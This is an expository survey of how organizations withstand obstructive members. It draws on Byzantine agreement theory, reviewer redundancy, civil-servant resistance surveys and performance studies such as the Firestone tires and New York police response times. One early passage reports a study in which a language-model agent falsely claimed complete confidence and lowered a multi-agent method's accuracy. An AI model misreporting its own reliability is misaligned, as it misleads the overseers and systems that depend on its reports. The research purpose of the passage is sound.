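Anna's difficulty was that Ben could misreport the commander's order. If the commander signs each order and nobody can forge the signature, Ben has to show her the order itself. Nobody can then change a loyal commander's order, however many people pass it on. If the commander signs "attack" for one lieutenant and "retreat" for the other, the two compare the documents and see that the commander is a traitor. They then take the same action because they follow the same rule for conflicting orders.

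With signed messages, three generals can cope with one traitor, and Lamport and colleagues give a procedure that works for any number of traitors. The office equivalent is forwarding the director's signed instruction in full instead of summarizing it in conversation. A saboteur can still refuse to forward it, but a colleague who receives a copy by another route will have the same text.

A signature shows who sent a message and that nobody has changed it, but not that the message is true or the order sensible. Lieutenants who all obey a treacherous commander's signed order to walk into a swamp still satisfy both conditions of the Byzantine generals problem. An agent's claims about its own reliability need a separate check for the same reason. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) reports tests with language models in which a method relying on each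 agent's stated confidence lost accuracy when one agent falsely claimed complete confidence.

With a trusted vote counter, a group needs fewer members to withstand a dishonest one. Suppose three reviewers each send one vote to a clerk, and everyone accepts the result the clerk announces. A dishonest reviewer can vote wrongly but can't mislead the others by telling one "yes" and another "no", because only the clerk's count matters. Two honest reviewers who agree always outvote one bad one, so three members are enough where the generals needed four. In general, a group of 2f + 1 reviewers can outvote f bad members if the honest reviewers agree. But honest reviewers sometimes err. With the same reviewers as before, two-out-of-three voting passes 99.3 percent of good proposals, and 90.3 percent if one reviewer always rejects.

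The saving comes from trusting the clerk, who can reverse any decision by miscounting or block it by never announcing the result. The organization can reduce this risk by publishing the signed votes so that anyone can repeat the count.

The reviewers must also judge the same material. Lamport and colleagues make this point about computers that vote on a result, since a faulty sensor may give each computer a different reading. In an office, an assistant who prepares the files could give one reviewer a version without the damaging appendix. The vote would split even though all three reviewers were honest, and nobody would suspect the assistant. A single shared file with a record of every change prevents this, though everyone would still be misled if the file itself were wrong.

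### Slow members and silent ones

The generals also need to know when to stop waiting. Lamport and colleagues assume that a general can detect a missing message, which they explain requires a time limit. To set one, the members must know the longest time an honest reply could take, and their clocks must roughly agree. Without a limit, a group can't distinguish a slow member from one who has failed.

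In *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985), Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved that if messages can take any length of time, no fixed procedure can guarantee that a group of computers reaches agreement when even one of them may stop without warning. This holds even if no computer sends false messages. If the others wait for a computer that has gone silent, they may wait forever, but if they go ahead without it, its answer may still arrive and conflict with what they decided.

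The approver who says she is "still reviewing" puts her colleagues in the same position. A deadline helps them only if they have also decided whether silence counts as approval or rejection. If all five reviewers must approve and silence counts as rejection, a silent reviewer still blocks the proposal, only sooner. If silence counts as approval, a reviewer can let bad work through by doing nothing. Under majority rule, the earlier figures apply to both cases. Good proposals still pass 98.6 percent of the time if a silent member counts as rejecting, and the pass rate for bad ones rises to 1.4 percent if the member counts as approving.

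An obstructer can still use all the time a deadline allows. Suppose a review takes one day, each reviewer has a limit of ten days, and one of the five always takes the full ten. If they review one after another, a proposal takes 14 days instead of five. If they all review at once and three approvals are enough, 98.6 percent of good proposals pass on the first day. Sah and Stiglitz likewise conclude that committees whose members review at the same time lose the least to delay and that hierarchies lose the most. Simultaneous review helps only if the committee can act on the third approval without waiting for the remaining votes.

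### How a shared fault cancels redundancy

All the figures so far for multiple reviewers assume that the reviewers err independently, an assumption Sah states explicitly for his committees. If they don't, the extra reviewers can lose most of their value. Suppose three reviewers check a flawed proposal, any of them can stop it, and each misses the flaw 5 percent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that all three miss it is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 8,000.

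Now suppose that one miss in ten has a common cause, such as a shared checklist that omits the relevant question. Each reviewer still misses the flaw 5 percent of the time, so a manager who looked only at individual error rates would notice nothing. But in 0.5 percent of cases, all three miss the flaw because of the common cause. Adding the small chance that they all miss it independently brings the total to 0.51 percent, or about one case in 196. That is 41 times the rate expected if all their errors were independent.

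Adding more reviewers with the same checklist barely improves this. Ten of them would all miss the flaw about once in 200 cases. Ten independent reviewers would all miss it about once in ten trillion cases, a rate so low that the assumption of independence is suspect. The organization would gain more by giving one of the original three reviewers a different checklist. If that reviewer's mistakes were then independent of the others', all three would miss the flaw in about 0.035 percent of cases, or once in 2,850.

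The same shared fault also weakens majority voting, raising the share of bad proposals that the five reviewers pass from 0.12 percent to 0.59 percent. If they always make the same mistakes, they pass 5 percent, the same as one reviewer would.

A saboteur can deliberately create a common cause of error. One vote in five gives a saboteur limited influence under majority rule, but a saboteur who also writes the summary that every reviewer reads can mislead the rest of the committee without casting a vote. The number of people who approve a decision is therefore weak evidence that it is safe unless one also knows what they all relied on.

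### Costs and human reactions

Extra reviewers take time, so organizations don't keep adding them. Mathematicians have shown that unreliable components, suitably arranged, can make a system that never fails, but Sah points out that this requires infinitely many components. He adds that communication between people is unreliable, so decisions would be imperfect even if extra reviewers took no time.

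Reviewing proposals in sequence can reduce the total hours of work. If 100 proposals arrive each month, half of them good, and each review takes an hour, a committee of five spends 500 hours when every member reviews every proposal. If the members review in sequence and the first rejection ends the review, they spend about 279 hours, since most bad proposals never get past the first reviewer. A majority committee that asks its members one at a time and stops as soon as three agree reaches the same decisions as it would with all five votes, in about 316 hours. Each decision takes longer, though, because the reviewers no longer work at the same time.

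The calculations also hold each person's behavior fixed, but real colleagues may notice that one member rejects everything and start to discount that vote or move the person to other work. The obstructer may also adapt, by saving rejections for the few proposals that matter most. An average over all proposals would then hide the damage, because the organization could pass 99 percent of its proposals and still reject the one it needed.

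The models also leave out the effect of a rule on morale. A reviewer who knows that four others will read the same file may read it less carefully. If each of the five passes 20 percent of bad proposals, a majority of them passes 5.8 percent, which is worse than the 5 percent passed by one careful reviewer working alone. Sah and Stiglitz suggest that their analysis may help explain why people in apparently important positions feel powerless. More important decisions need approval from more people, so each person has less effect on the result.

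## Surveys of civil servants: who obstructs, why and by what means

The calculations in formal theory assume an obstructive member and don't explain how an ordinary official becomes obstructive or how many would. Political scientists have studied these questions mainly among civil servants, who are hard to dismiss, have considerable discretion, and periodically get new political superiors whose aims they may oppose.

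### Supervisors, colleagues and the job

In *Working, Shirking, and Sabotage* (1997), the political scientists Brehm and Gates modeled officials who divide their effort among the three activities in the title. Schuster and colleagues draw their distinction between leaving a policy undone and actively damaging it from this book. In the standard economic model, called the principal-agent model, a superior gets a reluctant subordinate to work by monitoring and punishing. Brehm and Gates gave their officials opinions about policy, so some would work hard unwatched and others would undermine a policy they disliked.

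Brehm and Gates tested these ideas with computer simulations and with surveys, observational studies and administrative records of federal, state and local employees. One dataset, from 1966, recorded encounters between police officers and citizens in Boston, Chicago and Washington. They concluded that officials worked hard mainly because of the kind of job they had been hired to do and the influence of their colleagues and clients, and that supervisors' power to coerce them had little effect.

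This is plausible because a supervisor who spends half of a 40-hour week watching ten subordinates can watch each for only two hours, or 5 percent of the subordinate's week. Heavy penalties could make this supervision more effective, but civil service rules usually limit penalties. The finding is less reassuring for an agency whose staff mostly oppose a policy, because colleagues' influence may then work against the policy.

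Other evidence gives supervision a larger role. Princeton University's *Police officers highly motivated by supervisor scrutiny* (2017) describes a study of millions of records of New York police stopping and questioning pedestrians. In 2013 the department suddenly required officers to write their superiors a full justification of each stop. Immediately, a larger share of stops produced evidence of the suspected crime. Written justifications cover many more stops than a supervisor could attend. But they work best against careless action, since an officer who opposed the whole program could have satisfied the new rule by stopping nobody.

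In the survey of Brazilian federal employees under President Temer, Schuster and colleagues found that people who said their work was closely supervised, and people who thought they could easily be dismissed, were less willing to sabotage a harmful policy. Neither group was significantly less willing to object openly. An earlier American survey had found no significant effect of retribution. Schuster and colleagues suggest that Brazilian officials have more reason to fear losing their jobs because they have fewer good alternatives in the private sector.

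### What interviews can establish

Much of what researchers know about motives comes from interviews. For *What Motivates Bureaucrats?* (2000), the political scientist Marissa Martino Golden interviewed career staff in four US agencies whose work Ronald Reagan's appointees wanted to redirect or cut back. She sorted their reactions into leaving, speaking up, cooperating and neglecting the work. Career staff cooperated more often than the appointees' suspicion of them would suggest, although lawyers in the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division argued back hard.

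Rosemary O'Leary, a scholar of public administration, looked for officials who had resisted. She called working against the stated or implied wishes of one's superiors "guerrilla government" and compiled 30 methods that dissatisfied officials use. The list includes open methods, such as confronting the person responsible or resigning, and covert ones, such as stalling, leaking information, or ghostwriting letters and testimony for a friendly interest group. According to Schuster and colleagues' summary of her findings, officials tend to choose covert methods when the alternatives have greater downsides or don't work, and above all when a policy violates their sense of right and wrong. She also found that some guerrillas had petty, self-interested motives.

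Interviews can show the order of events, such as whether an official complained to a manager before calling a reporter, but they can't establish how common such conduct is. A researcher who seeks out resisters learns little about the colleagues who received the same order and carried it out. People also describe their own past favorably, and someone who held up files out of spite is unlikely to volunteer for an interview about ethics.

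### How a list experiment protects the respondent

Officials may be just as reluctant to admit misconduct in a questionnaire. A list experiment addresses this by asking respondents only how many items on a list apply to them, not which ones. Guedes-Neto (2026) explains the method in *Experimentos de survey na administração pública brasileira*, using data collected from Brazilian municipal officials shortly before Jair Bolsonaro succeeded Michel Temer as president.

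The respondents read that some assignments lead officials to put in less effort, for example by passing work to colleagues, doing only part of it or missing deadlines. They then said how many of the listed projects would have this effect on an official, without saying which. Half the respondents, chosen at random, saw four projects:

- one similar to the official's usual work
- one that benefits only the official's own political group
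- one that is completely new and requires training
- one that gives an advantage to groups the official opposes

Half of the respondents saw a list of four projects. The other half saw the same four plus a fifth, which reduces citizens' political freedoms, such as freedom of speech or of the press. The first group counted 1.96 projects on average and the second 2.77. Because respondents were assigned to the lists at random, the difference suggests that about 81 percent counted the fifth project, but nobody can tell which respondents did.

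The protection fails for anyone who counts all five items, since that answer reveals that they chose the sensitive one. Researchers therefore pick items that few people would choose together, such as a project that helps the respondent's own side and one that helps the other. The method also assumes that respondents count honestly and that the fifth item doesn't change how they judge the first four.

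Anonymity makes the estimate much less precise. With 73 people in each group, the margin of error is about 35 percentage points either way, so the true share could be as low as 46 percent. A direct question to the same 146 people would have a margin of about 6 points, if they all answered truthfully. The wording also limits the result. The question describes shirking, and it is about an official in general, so the answers measure what respondents expect of their colleagues as much as what they would do themselves.

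### How many say they would resist

*Bureaucratic Resistance in Times of Democratic Backsliding* (Guedes-Neto and Peters, 2025) reports survey experiments with 942 officials in the United States, Britain and Brazil. Many officials in all three countries were ready to resist policies that contribute to democratic backsliding, the gradual weakening of democratic institutions, often by elected leaders. Brazilians were the most willing, followed by the British and then the Americans. The ranking may partly reflect timing, since the Americans answered after Joe Biden's election, while Donald Trump was alleging fraud, and the British answered as Boris Johnson was taking Britain out of the European Union.

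Government lawyers are important to study because, as Verfassungsblog's *The Legal Profession in the Executive Branch* (2025) argues, their legal positions can hinder or enable the weakening of democratic institutions. Lobo, Marinho and colleagues (2025) used two list experiments to separate shirking from sabotage among 557 Brazilian treasury attorneys, who served under a far-right president. Many attorneys were willing to shirk an antidemocratic order, and fewer were willing to sabotage the government's plans. Resistance, especially sabotage, was stronger among attorneys who were not political appointees and who saw their role as autonomous.

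Spare staff help more against shirking than against sabotage. A colleague can take over a case that someone has left untouched, but can fix a deliberately weak argument only if they notice it before the deadline.

Schuster and colleagues asked respondents how often they would react in various ways if management insisted on a policy that the respondents were convinced was against the public interest and could seriously harm society.

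| Reaction | Would do so "often" or "almost always" |
|---|---|
| Try to convince management to stop the policy | 64.3% |
| Privately try to convince colleagues not to carry it out | 38.3% |
| Resign rather than carry it out | 33.7% |
| Privately try to inform outside groups or the media | 30.4% |
| Privately try to disobey and not carry it out | 25.1% |
| Privately try to undermine it inside the agency | 24.4% |

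About 12 percent would often use all four private methods, while 7.5 percent would rarely or never react in any of the six ways. In this survey, the figures for disobeying and undermining are nearly equal, whereas the attorneys were clearly more willing to shirk. The two surveys differ in too many ways to identify the reason, but officials answering a direct question may be especially reluctant to admit that they would not do their jobs.

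Persuading colleagues was the most popular covert method. It also most weakens the protection of having several people do the same work. If one official in five obstructs, the other four provide that protection only as long as the first doesn't persuade them to obstruct too.

### Dedicated officials and harmful orders

Hiring people who are devoted to public service may not prevent obstruction. In the survey under Temer, Schuster and colleagues measured public service motivation with 16 statements, such as "I am prepared to make sacrifices for the good of society". On a scale from 0 to 4, each additional point of motivation was associated with a rise of 0.2 points in willingness to sabotage a harmful policy, 0.5 in willingness to resign and 0.7 in willingness to object. Dedication was therefore linked much more strongly to open objection than to sabotage.

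Sabotage was most closely associated with attraction to public service, the wish to do work that helps the community. Compassion and readiness for self-sacrifice mattered much less. Schuster and colleagues infer that some officials see thwarting a bad policy as part of doing the job well. If so, these officials already think they are doing their duty, and appeals to duty would not stop them.

These correlations come from a single questionnaire, and people who like to describe themselves as self-sacrificing may also like to describe themselves as brave. In the question, the official was already convinced that the policy was harmful, so the result does not suggest that dedicated officials obstruct ordinary policies they merely dislike, and they may well be the most reliable officials in everyday work.

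Dedicated officials may also leave. Those who would often consider quitting over a harmful policy were nearly four times as willing to sabotage it as those who would stay. They were also more willing to speak up (79 percent, compared with 56 percent). Over time, an agency under such leaders could see less obstruction simply because these officials have left, and it would also have lost the people most likely to warn it about its mistakes.

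Managers were less willing than other staff to sabotage and more willing to object. This may be because they have access to decision-makers and so have less need to act in secret. Another possible explanation is that agencies promote people who don't secretly cause trouble, or who don't admit to it.

### How colleagues and protection change the form

*The Organizational Dynamics of Bureaucratic Resistance to Undemocratic Pressures* (2026), by Mariana Costa Silveira and five coauthors, tested whether an official's surroundings affect the choice between open and silent resistance. In its conjoint experiment, 2,481 Brazilian officials each judged six invented situations, and researchers compared their reactions as several features varied at random. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the features were the official's network at work, professional network outside it, the agency's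 expertise, and the protection for whistleblowers.

Support from peers and professional associations increased open resistance, as did credible channels for objecting. Disagreement among peers reduced silent resistance. A likely reason is that silent resistance depends on colleagues' cooperation. Colleagues can see that a file has not moved, and they may report the delay or do the work themselves if they think the order is legitimate. This fits Brehm and Gates's conclusion that colleagues influence officials more than supervisors do.

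Random assignment makes the comparison between situations fairly trustworthy, but fewer than 1 percent of the 296,048 invited officials completed the survey, and those who did may care more about the subject than the rest. The rise in open resistance could come from officials who would otherwise have stalled or from officials who would otherwise have complied. Protection replaces covert resistance with open resistance only in the first case.

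Managers can also influence the form resistance takes. In *Does Bureaucracy Strike Back?*, Geys, van Luttervelt and colleagues ran survey experiments with Norwegian central government staff. They found that civil servants became less loyal in response to democratic backsliding and reacted with attempts at sabotage, objections inside and outside the organization, and thoughts of leaving. When a manager signaled willingness to follow the government's wishes, civil servants became more inclined to object or to consider leaving.

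*The agency of (public) agencies* (2026) studies organizational protections as civil servants perceive them, because formal protections may do little if officials don't believe in them. Costa Silveira's team had earlier interviewed about 400 Brazilian civil servants, who described intense questioning, threats and lawsuits after they resisted orders. Tenure kept them employed, but tenured managers could still lose their management posts.

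### From what officials say to what they do

Guedes-Neto warns that fewer officials may sabotage authoritarian policies in daily work than his experiments suggest, because hiding a minister's file puts an official's career at risk and answering a survey does not. Temer's approval had fallen to 3 percent in some polls by the end of the fieldwork in 2017, so defying him may have seemed more admirable than defying a popular president.

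The answers could also understate obstruction. Schuster and colleagues ran their survey with Brazil's planning ministry and national school of public administration. Even if researchers promise confidentiality, some officials will hesitate to admit in a survey connected with the government that they would undermine it. Nobody knows which bias is larger, so the percentages are better for comparing groups and methods than for predicting how many people in an office will obstruct.

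Even real resistance may fail. For *Political Control and Bureaucratic Resistance*, Bersch and Lotta interviewed more than 100 officials about Brazil's environmental agencies, where merit-based selection and protection from dismissal should have made resistance easy. Bolsonaro met resistance at first, then changed his methods and came to dominate many key parts of the bureaucracy. Leaders and obstructers learn from each other's methods. Finding out whether officials who disagree with a government deliver worse results requires performance records.

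### Defense of the law or unaccountable power

Most of these researchers treat resistance to antidemocratic orders as a safeguard. Elected leaders can weaken courts, the press and elections step by step, and officials often see the orders before anyone else and are the last people who can refuse them. On this view, officials owe loyalty to the law and the constitution as well as to the minister, and an official who delays an unlawful order protects the public from a harm that a court might not recognize until years later.

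The opposing argument starts from the fact that officials are unelected. The Ideas Letter's *Bureaucracy Reconsidered* acknowledges that politicians can corrupt a civil service by filling it with loyalists, but describes a second imbalance, in which officials disregard legitimate decisions or pursue their own agenda. It cites the public administration scholar Don Kettl, who observes that officials can undermine new leaders by doing either nothing or everything those leaders want. Voters can't remove an official who quietly makes a policy fail, and they may blame the minister, whom they can remove.

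Bauer (2023), in *Administrative responses to democratic backsliding*, finds officials badly prepared for this dilemma because they are trained to carry out political choices neutrally. Whether covert resistance is defensible depends largely on how far one trusts officials to judge which orders are illegitimate. Schuster and colleagues' question named no policy, so each respondent had to imagine one. An official who would thwart a carbon tax and an official who would thwart its repeal could both tick "often", each convinced that they were defending the public. Anyone who defends covert resistance has to accept both cases or explain why one is justified and the other is not.

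Secrecy makes the problem worse, because courts, legislatures and newspapers cannot examine reasons that an official hides. The case for secrecy is strongest when an order is plainly unlawful and objecting openly would only get the official replaced by someone more compliant. It is much weaker in an ordinary policy dispute, where the official can still persuade, appeal or resign.

### Procedures for objecting openly

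German law tries to settle such conflicts by making objection a duty. The civil service statute, in a version published by the Landesschulamt Sachsen-Anhalt, a state education authority, requires officials to advise their superiors and carry out their orders, but also makes them fully and personally responsible for the lawfulness of their actions. An official who doubts that an order is lawful must tell the immediate superior without delay and, if the order stands, take the objection to the next superior up. If that superior confirms the order, the official must carry it out but is no longer responsible for it. This does not apply to orders that violate human dignity or require an act the official can recognize as an offense.

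The procedure needs a superior to appeal to, and it is less obvious who that is for an elected county head. The *KWBG*, a Bavarian statute published by Gesetze Bayern, therefore specifies that county heads carrying out state tasks appeal first to the head of the authority that gave the order and then to the head of the authority above it.

Under this system, the duty to object lets a single official delay an order but usually not stop it. Two superiors have to take responsibility for the order, and the official can ask for written confirmation, which may make them reconsider. Officials who obstruct covertly also have a weaker excuse, because they were obliged to raise any doubts. But the duty covers only whether an order is lawful, not whether it is wise, and it offers little protection when both superiors want the unlawful result.

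The US State Department created its dissent channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War, for disagreements about policy. Employees can send a dissenting message to the department's policy planning staff and are supposed to receive a substantive reply without suffering reprisals. Their dissent does not suspend the policy. In January 2017 about a thousand employees signed a message against President Trump's ban on travelers from seven mostly Muslim countries. The White House press secretary responded that they should get with the program or go, which made the rule against reprisals less reassuring.

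There is little evidence that such procedures reduce covert resistance. Costa Silveira's experiment supports the claim that credible channels encourage people to object openly. But in the survey by Schuster and colleagues, 74 percent of the officials who would often use some form of sabotage would also often try to persuade management, a higher share than among all respondents. An official who objects through such a channel and is overruled may therefore still obstruct.

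A better test would introduce an objection procedure in some offices before others and compare how many orders stall without explanation. Counting formal objections would not be enough, because the count could rise whether people objected instead of obstructing in secret or did both.

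## Experiments and performance records: what an uncooperative member costs

Researchers have used experiments and records of finished work, such as what a contract cost or how long a tire lasted, to estimate how much work an organization loses when a member is uncooperative. Surveys of officials don't show this loss.

### One bad member in a small team

The best-known work on uncooperative team members, *How, When, and Why Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Felps, Mitchell and Byington, 2006), is a review that uses earlier studies to model how one persistently negative member can damage a small group. It covers members who withhold effort, constantly express bad moods, or insult or embarrass their colleagues. It leaves out sabotage because sabotage harms the organization more than the teammates. Of the three behaviors, withholding effort is closest to obstruction, and one of the paper's examples,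 hiding an ability so that others will do the work, is covert underperformance.

People often say that groups with a bad apple perform 30 to 40 percent worse than others. Coding Horror's blog post *The Bad Apple* attributes that figure, which is not from the review, to a separate experiment by Felps. A secondhand summary is weak support for so large an effect.

The review relies mainly on studies of personality. In one from 1998, Murray Barrick and three coauthors gave personality tests to 51 manufacturing teams and asked whether a team's lowest score predicted its results, as the theory of the weakest member suggests. Team performance had a correlation of 0.34 with the lowest conscientiousness score and 0.32 with the lowest agreeableness score, so each accounts for about a tenth of the differences in performance between teams. The lowest scores were better than the average or highest scores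 at predicting how well members communicated and whether they thought the workload was fair. In a laboratory study by another group, the lowest conscientiousness score accounted for only about 3 percent of the differences in performance.

These results fit the idea that one member can hold back a team, but a personality score does not measure obstruction. Felps and colleagues point out that a careless person can work carefully for a while. Conversely, an approver who obstructs work by demanding one more review of every file might score very high on conscientiousness.

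An experiment on creativity gives a better idea of how members affect one another. Groups of socially calm people produced 85.5 ideas on average, and groups of socially anxious people produced 45.8. If individual contributions had simply added up, groups with two calm and two anxious members would have produced about 66. They produced 53.2, so the calm members probably contributed less than they would have in an all-calm group. Nobody was trying to hinder the group.

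However, bad behavior does not always spread more easily than good behavior. In another experiment, Sigal Barsade placed a trained actor in each group to display a good or bad mood. The other members partly adopted the actor's mood. Barsade had expected bad moods to spread more than good ones, but they did not.

### When colleagues stop contributing too

Economists study this kind of spread with a public-goods game. In a standard version, four players each receive 20 tokens and decide how many to put into a common pot. For every token in the pot, each player receives 0.4 tokens. A contributed token is therefore worth 1.6 tokens to the group but only 0.4 to the person who gave it.

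If everyone contributes everything, each player ends with 32 tokens. If one player contributes nothing, that player ends with 44 and the other three with 24 each. The group's total falls from 128 to 116, a loss of 12 tokens. But the other three may also stop contributing to avoid being exploited. The total then drops to 80, a loss of 48 tokens, three quarters of which comes from their reaction.

The economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter ran games of this kind with and without a chance to punish other players. Without punishment, contributions fell over the rounds. When players could pay one token to take three away from someone else, contributions rose, even when the experimenters formed new groups after every round so that a player who punished someone would not benefit from that person's better behavior later.

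If the three contributors together spend five tokens on punishing the free rider, the free rider loses 15 tokens and ends with 29, less than the 32 they would have earned by contributing. But the punishment costs the group 20 tokens in all, more than the 12 it lost through the free riding. The group benefits only if punishment changes what people do in later rounds, or if the threat alone is enough to deter free riding.

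People can also punish the wrong person. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran the game in 16 cities and found that in some of them, players who contributed little often punished those who contributed more. Punishment did much less to increase cooperation in those cities. An obstructer with power over colleagues could also punish the cooperative ones, for example by making unjust complaints about good workers, as the OSS manual advises. An organization can reduce this risk by having someone outside the dispute confirm a penalty before it takes effect.

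### Sanction, exclusion and reassignment

Unlike the players in these games, colleagues of a covert obstructer can't see exactly what everyone has contributed, and their response depends on what they think is causing the poor work. Research reviewed by Felps and colleagues suggests that people tend to pressure a teammate who seems able to improve and reject one whose bad behavior seems permanent. But they sympathize with a teammate who tries and lacks the ability, and they often make up for the missing work. An employee who deliberately botches the accounts and looks bewildered may therefore get help instead of a reprimand.

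Pressure from colleagues can be effective when they can see that someone is doing too little. In the Hawthorne studies of factory workers, men who thought a coworker was doing too little would hit him on the upper arm and criticize his laziness. This worked better than supervision or financial incentives. Brehm and Gates found that colleagues had a similar influence among civil servants.

Exclusion is a stronger remedy, and the threat of it may be enough. Norbert Kerr and colleagues (2009) found that people can become more cooperative when their group can exclude uncooperative members. The threat works less well on someone who is about to leave anyway or whom the employer can't dismiss.

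Teams can also rearrange the work so that fewer people depend on the difficult member. Felps and colleagues give the example of university teachers who abandon a joint curriculum to avoid working with one frustrating colleague. This limits the damage, but students lose the joint curriculum. A licensing office could similarly give the hostile approver a separate set of files. Late decisions would then affect only those applicants, who would still need a way to get their files moved.

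The experimental evidence is strongest for sanctions against visible free riding. There is some support for exclusion and little evidence on reassignment. Felps and colleagues found little evidence on the net effect of either pressuring or rejecting a negative member. They expect the worst damage when colleagues can do neither, for example because the person has rare skills, controls rewards or occupies a critical point in the workflow. Colleagues may then withdraw, lash out or take revenge, which adds to the damage.

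### Procurement officers under the other party's president

The largest study of real work examined US government procurement officers, who choose suppliers and oversee contracts. In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023) combined federal personnel records with voter registrations and identified the officers responsible for about 1.08 million contracts for services and construction. The data include more than 15,000 officers.

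Spenkuch and colleagues compared each officer with the same officer under another president, because Democratic and Republican officers may work in different departments and buy different things. A Democratic officer was politically aligned under Barack Obama and misaligned under George W. Bush and Donald Trump, and the reverse was true of a Republican. They also compared contracts from the same month, so that a general rise in costs would not look like an effect of politics.

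The average contract cost 18.6 percent more than its initial value. Under a misaligned officer, the overrun was larger by about 1 percent of the initial value, or about 6 percent of the average overrun. On a $100,000 contract, the expected overrun would rise from roughly $18,600 to $19,700. An earlier version of the study, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2021), put the increase at 8 percent of the average overrun.

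The effect was larger for contracts where an officer's effort probably matters more. Alignment changed the overrun by 1.8 percent of the initial value for contracts worth at least $25,000, but had no clear effect on smaller ones. Contracts expected to last at least 148 days also ran later under misaligned officers. The effects were similar in size for Democrats and Republicans, so one unpopular president is unlikely to explain the result.

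The main rival explanation is that managers gave misaligned officers harder work. Spenkuch and colleagues found no sign of this in the number, size, expected length or predicted difficulty of the contracts. They also found no evidence that good performance helped officers' careers less when the other party was in power.

The researchers speculate that misaligned officers were less motivated. In a large survey of federal employees, people who were likely to be Democrats reported making more effort and identifying more with their agency's mission under Democratic presidents. The survey was anonymous and didn't ask about party, so the researchers estimated each respondent's politics from sex, minority status and department.

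Low morale is a more natural explanation than sabotage. The average loss is small and appears among officers of both parties. If many officers were trying to wreck programs, one might also expect a change in how often contracts ended early, but there was no clear change. Still, the data can't distinguish an officer whose morale is low from one who deliberately lets costs rise. An average can also hide a few extreme cases. If 19 misaligned officers in 20 worked as well as ever and the twentieth raised overruns by 22 percent of contract value, the average overrun would rise by only 1.1 percent of contract value.

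### Tires and machines made during labor disputes

A much more damaging case began at a Firestone tire factory in Decatur, Illinois, in early 1994, when the company demanded longer shifts that alternated between day and night and a 30 percent pay cut for new employees. The union contract expired in April, and workers went on strike in July. The company hired replacements and later took back many strikers before the two sides agreed on a contract in December 1996. In 2000 Firestone and Ford announced a recall of 14.4 million tires after the tread had suddenly come off many of them.

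Krueger and Mas (2002), in *Strikes, Scabs and Tread Separations*, compared tires that the Decatur factory made during the dispute with tires it made before and after, and with the same size of tire from factories in North Carolina and Quebec. They used injury and damage claims, complaints to the US road safety agency and Firestone's own laboratory tests. All three sources indicated that Decatur made worse tires during the dispute. Krueger and Mas estimated that the excess defects accounted for about 35 of the 67 fatal accidents linked to this size of tire in the complaints data, and for about 46 deaths.

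The timing of the complaints does not fit well with the common view that untrained replacement workers were to blame. Complaints were high for tires made in the first half of 1994, when the regular workers were still at their jobs and the company was demanding concessions. They were relatively low for tires made early in the strike and in early 1995, when large numbers of replacements were building them. Complaint rates were highest for tires made from late 1995 to mid-1996, when replacements and returning strikers worked side by side. The union said supervisors gave the returning strikers the hardest jobs on the worst machines.

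The new 12-hour shifts may have tired workers, but they can't explain the first peak, which came before the company introduced them. Firestone blamed the design of the Ford Explorer, but that can't explain why Decatur's tires did worse in a laboratory. Krueger and Mas concluded that labor strife caused many of the defects, though they called their evidence circumstantial. Inspectors may also have become less vigilant, and some other factor could have changed in Decatur and then changed back.

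None of this proves that anyone weakened a tire on purpose. The same complaints could have come from angry workers taking less care, people who disliked each other failing to pass on warnings, or a few workers doing deliberate damage.

In *Labor Unrest and the Quality of Production*, Mas (2007) found a similar but less deadly pattern at Caterpillar, a construction machinery maker whose dispute with the United Auto Workers lasted from 1991 to 1998. The evidence of deliberate slacking is better here because the union's official policy was to work to rule. Mas examined more than 48,000 used machines sold at auction, comparing American machines from the dispute years with machines from other years and with Caterpillar's foreign production, mainly from Europe and Japan.

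Buyers paid about 5 percent less for machines from the affected plants and years, and were more likely to resell them. Mas estimated that poorer quality caused a total loss of at least $400 million.

Independent appraisers also gave the machines lower ratings, which bidders had not seen at the time of the sale. This is evidence against the possibility that the machines were sound and buyers paid less only because they had heard rumors of bad workmanship. Other changes are harder to separate from the workers' conduct. Caterpillar introduced new machine tools early in the dispute, and during an 18-month strike it staffed its plants partly with office employees and temporary workers.

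Caterpillar's own results would have been a misleading measure of the damage. Sales rose 23 percent in 1994, and Mas calculated that the company probably saved more on labor than the poor quality cost. But Caterpillar did not absorb all of the losses, because some fell on customers who had bought inferior machines.

### Police who arrive later

Police slowdowns are easier to measure than careless workmanship, because emergency services record when someone calls and when officers arrive. On June 30, 2020, New York's city council voted 32 to 17 for a budget that its supporters presented as a $1 billion cut to the police. Police unions opposed it. *Political Power of Bureaucratic Agents* (Wirsching, 2023) used more than nine million emergency calls to test whether police then took longer to reach districts whose council members had supported the cut.

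She used the fire department's medical calls as a comparison because traffic and the pandemic affected ambulances too, but the fire department's budget had grown. After the vote, the gap between police and fire response times grew by about 2.5 minutes in districts whose members had opposed the cut and by about 4 minutes in districts whose members had supported it. She estimates the political effect as the extra 1.5 minutes, or about 11 percent of the average response time of 13.4 minutes.

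The estimate is imprecise, and the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly three minutes. A separate comparison of calls close to the borders between supporting and opposing districts gave a delay of 68 seconds. The largest increases were among calls that already took longest. These were often about disputes, traffic accidents or crimes no longer in progress, where officers have more freedom to decide how quickly to respond.

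The budget cut could have slowed the police without anyone obstructing. According to Wirsching (2022), an earlier version of the study, the council cut overtime and canceled a class of about 1,160 recruits. She therefore compared districts served by the same police precinct, where a general staff shortage should affect them all. But precinct commanders could still have moved officers from one district to another, and the department refused her request for deployment data. Response times also showed some sign of diverging in June, before the vote, perhaps because officers already knew how council members would vote or because of that month's protests.

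Union statements suggest a motive but don't show whether officers were ordered to respond slowly. Police unions publicly blamed council members for slow responses and urged voters to hold them responsible. In 2014, during an earlier conflict with the mayor, the city's largest police union had told officers to send at least two units to every call, however minor. If ten cars can normally handle ten calls an hour, they can handle at most five under that rule, though each car still appears to be working carefully. Wirsching found no clear evidence of a similar instruction in 2020.

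A slowdown by officials can put pressure on politicians because voters see poor service without knowing its cause. In the mathematical model in Heo and Wirsching's *Bureaucratic Resistance and Policy Inefficiency*, officials have the most reason to resist a reform when voters are undecided about it, because worse service changes few votes if most voters already strongly support or oppose the reform. A reform that would have worked can therefore fail at the polls, and a bad one can survive because politicians blame the officials for its results.

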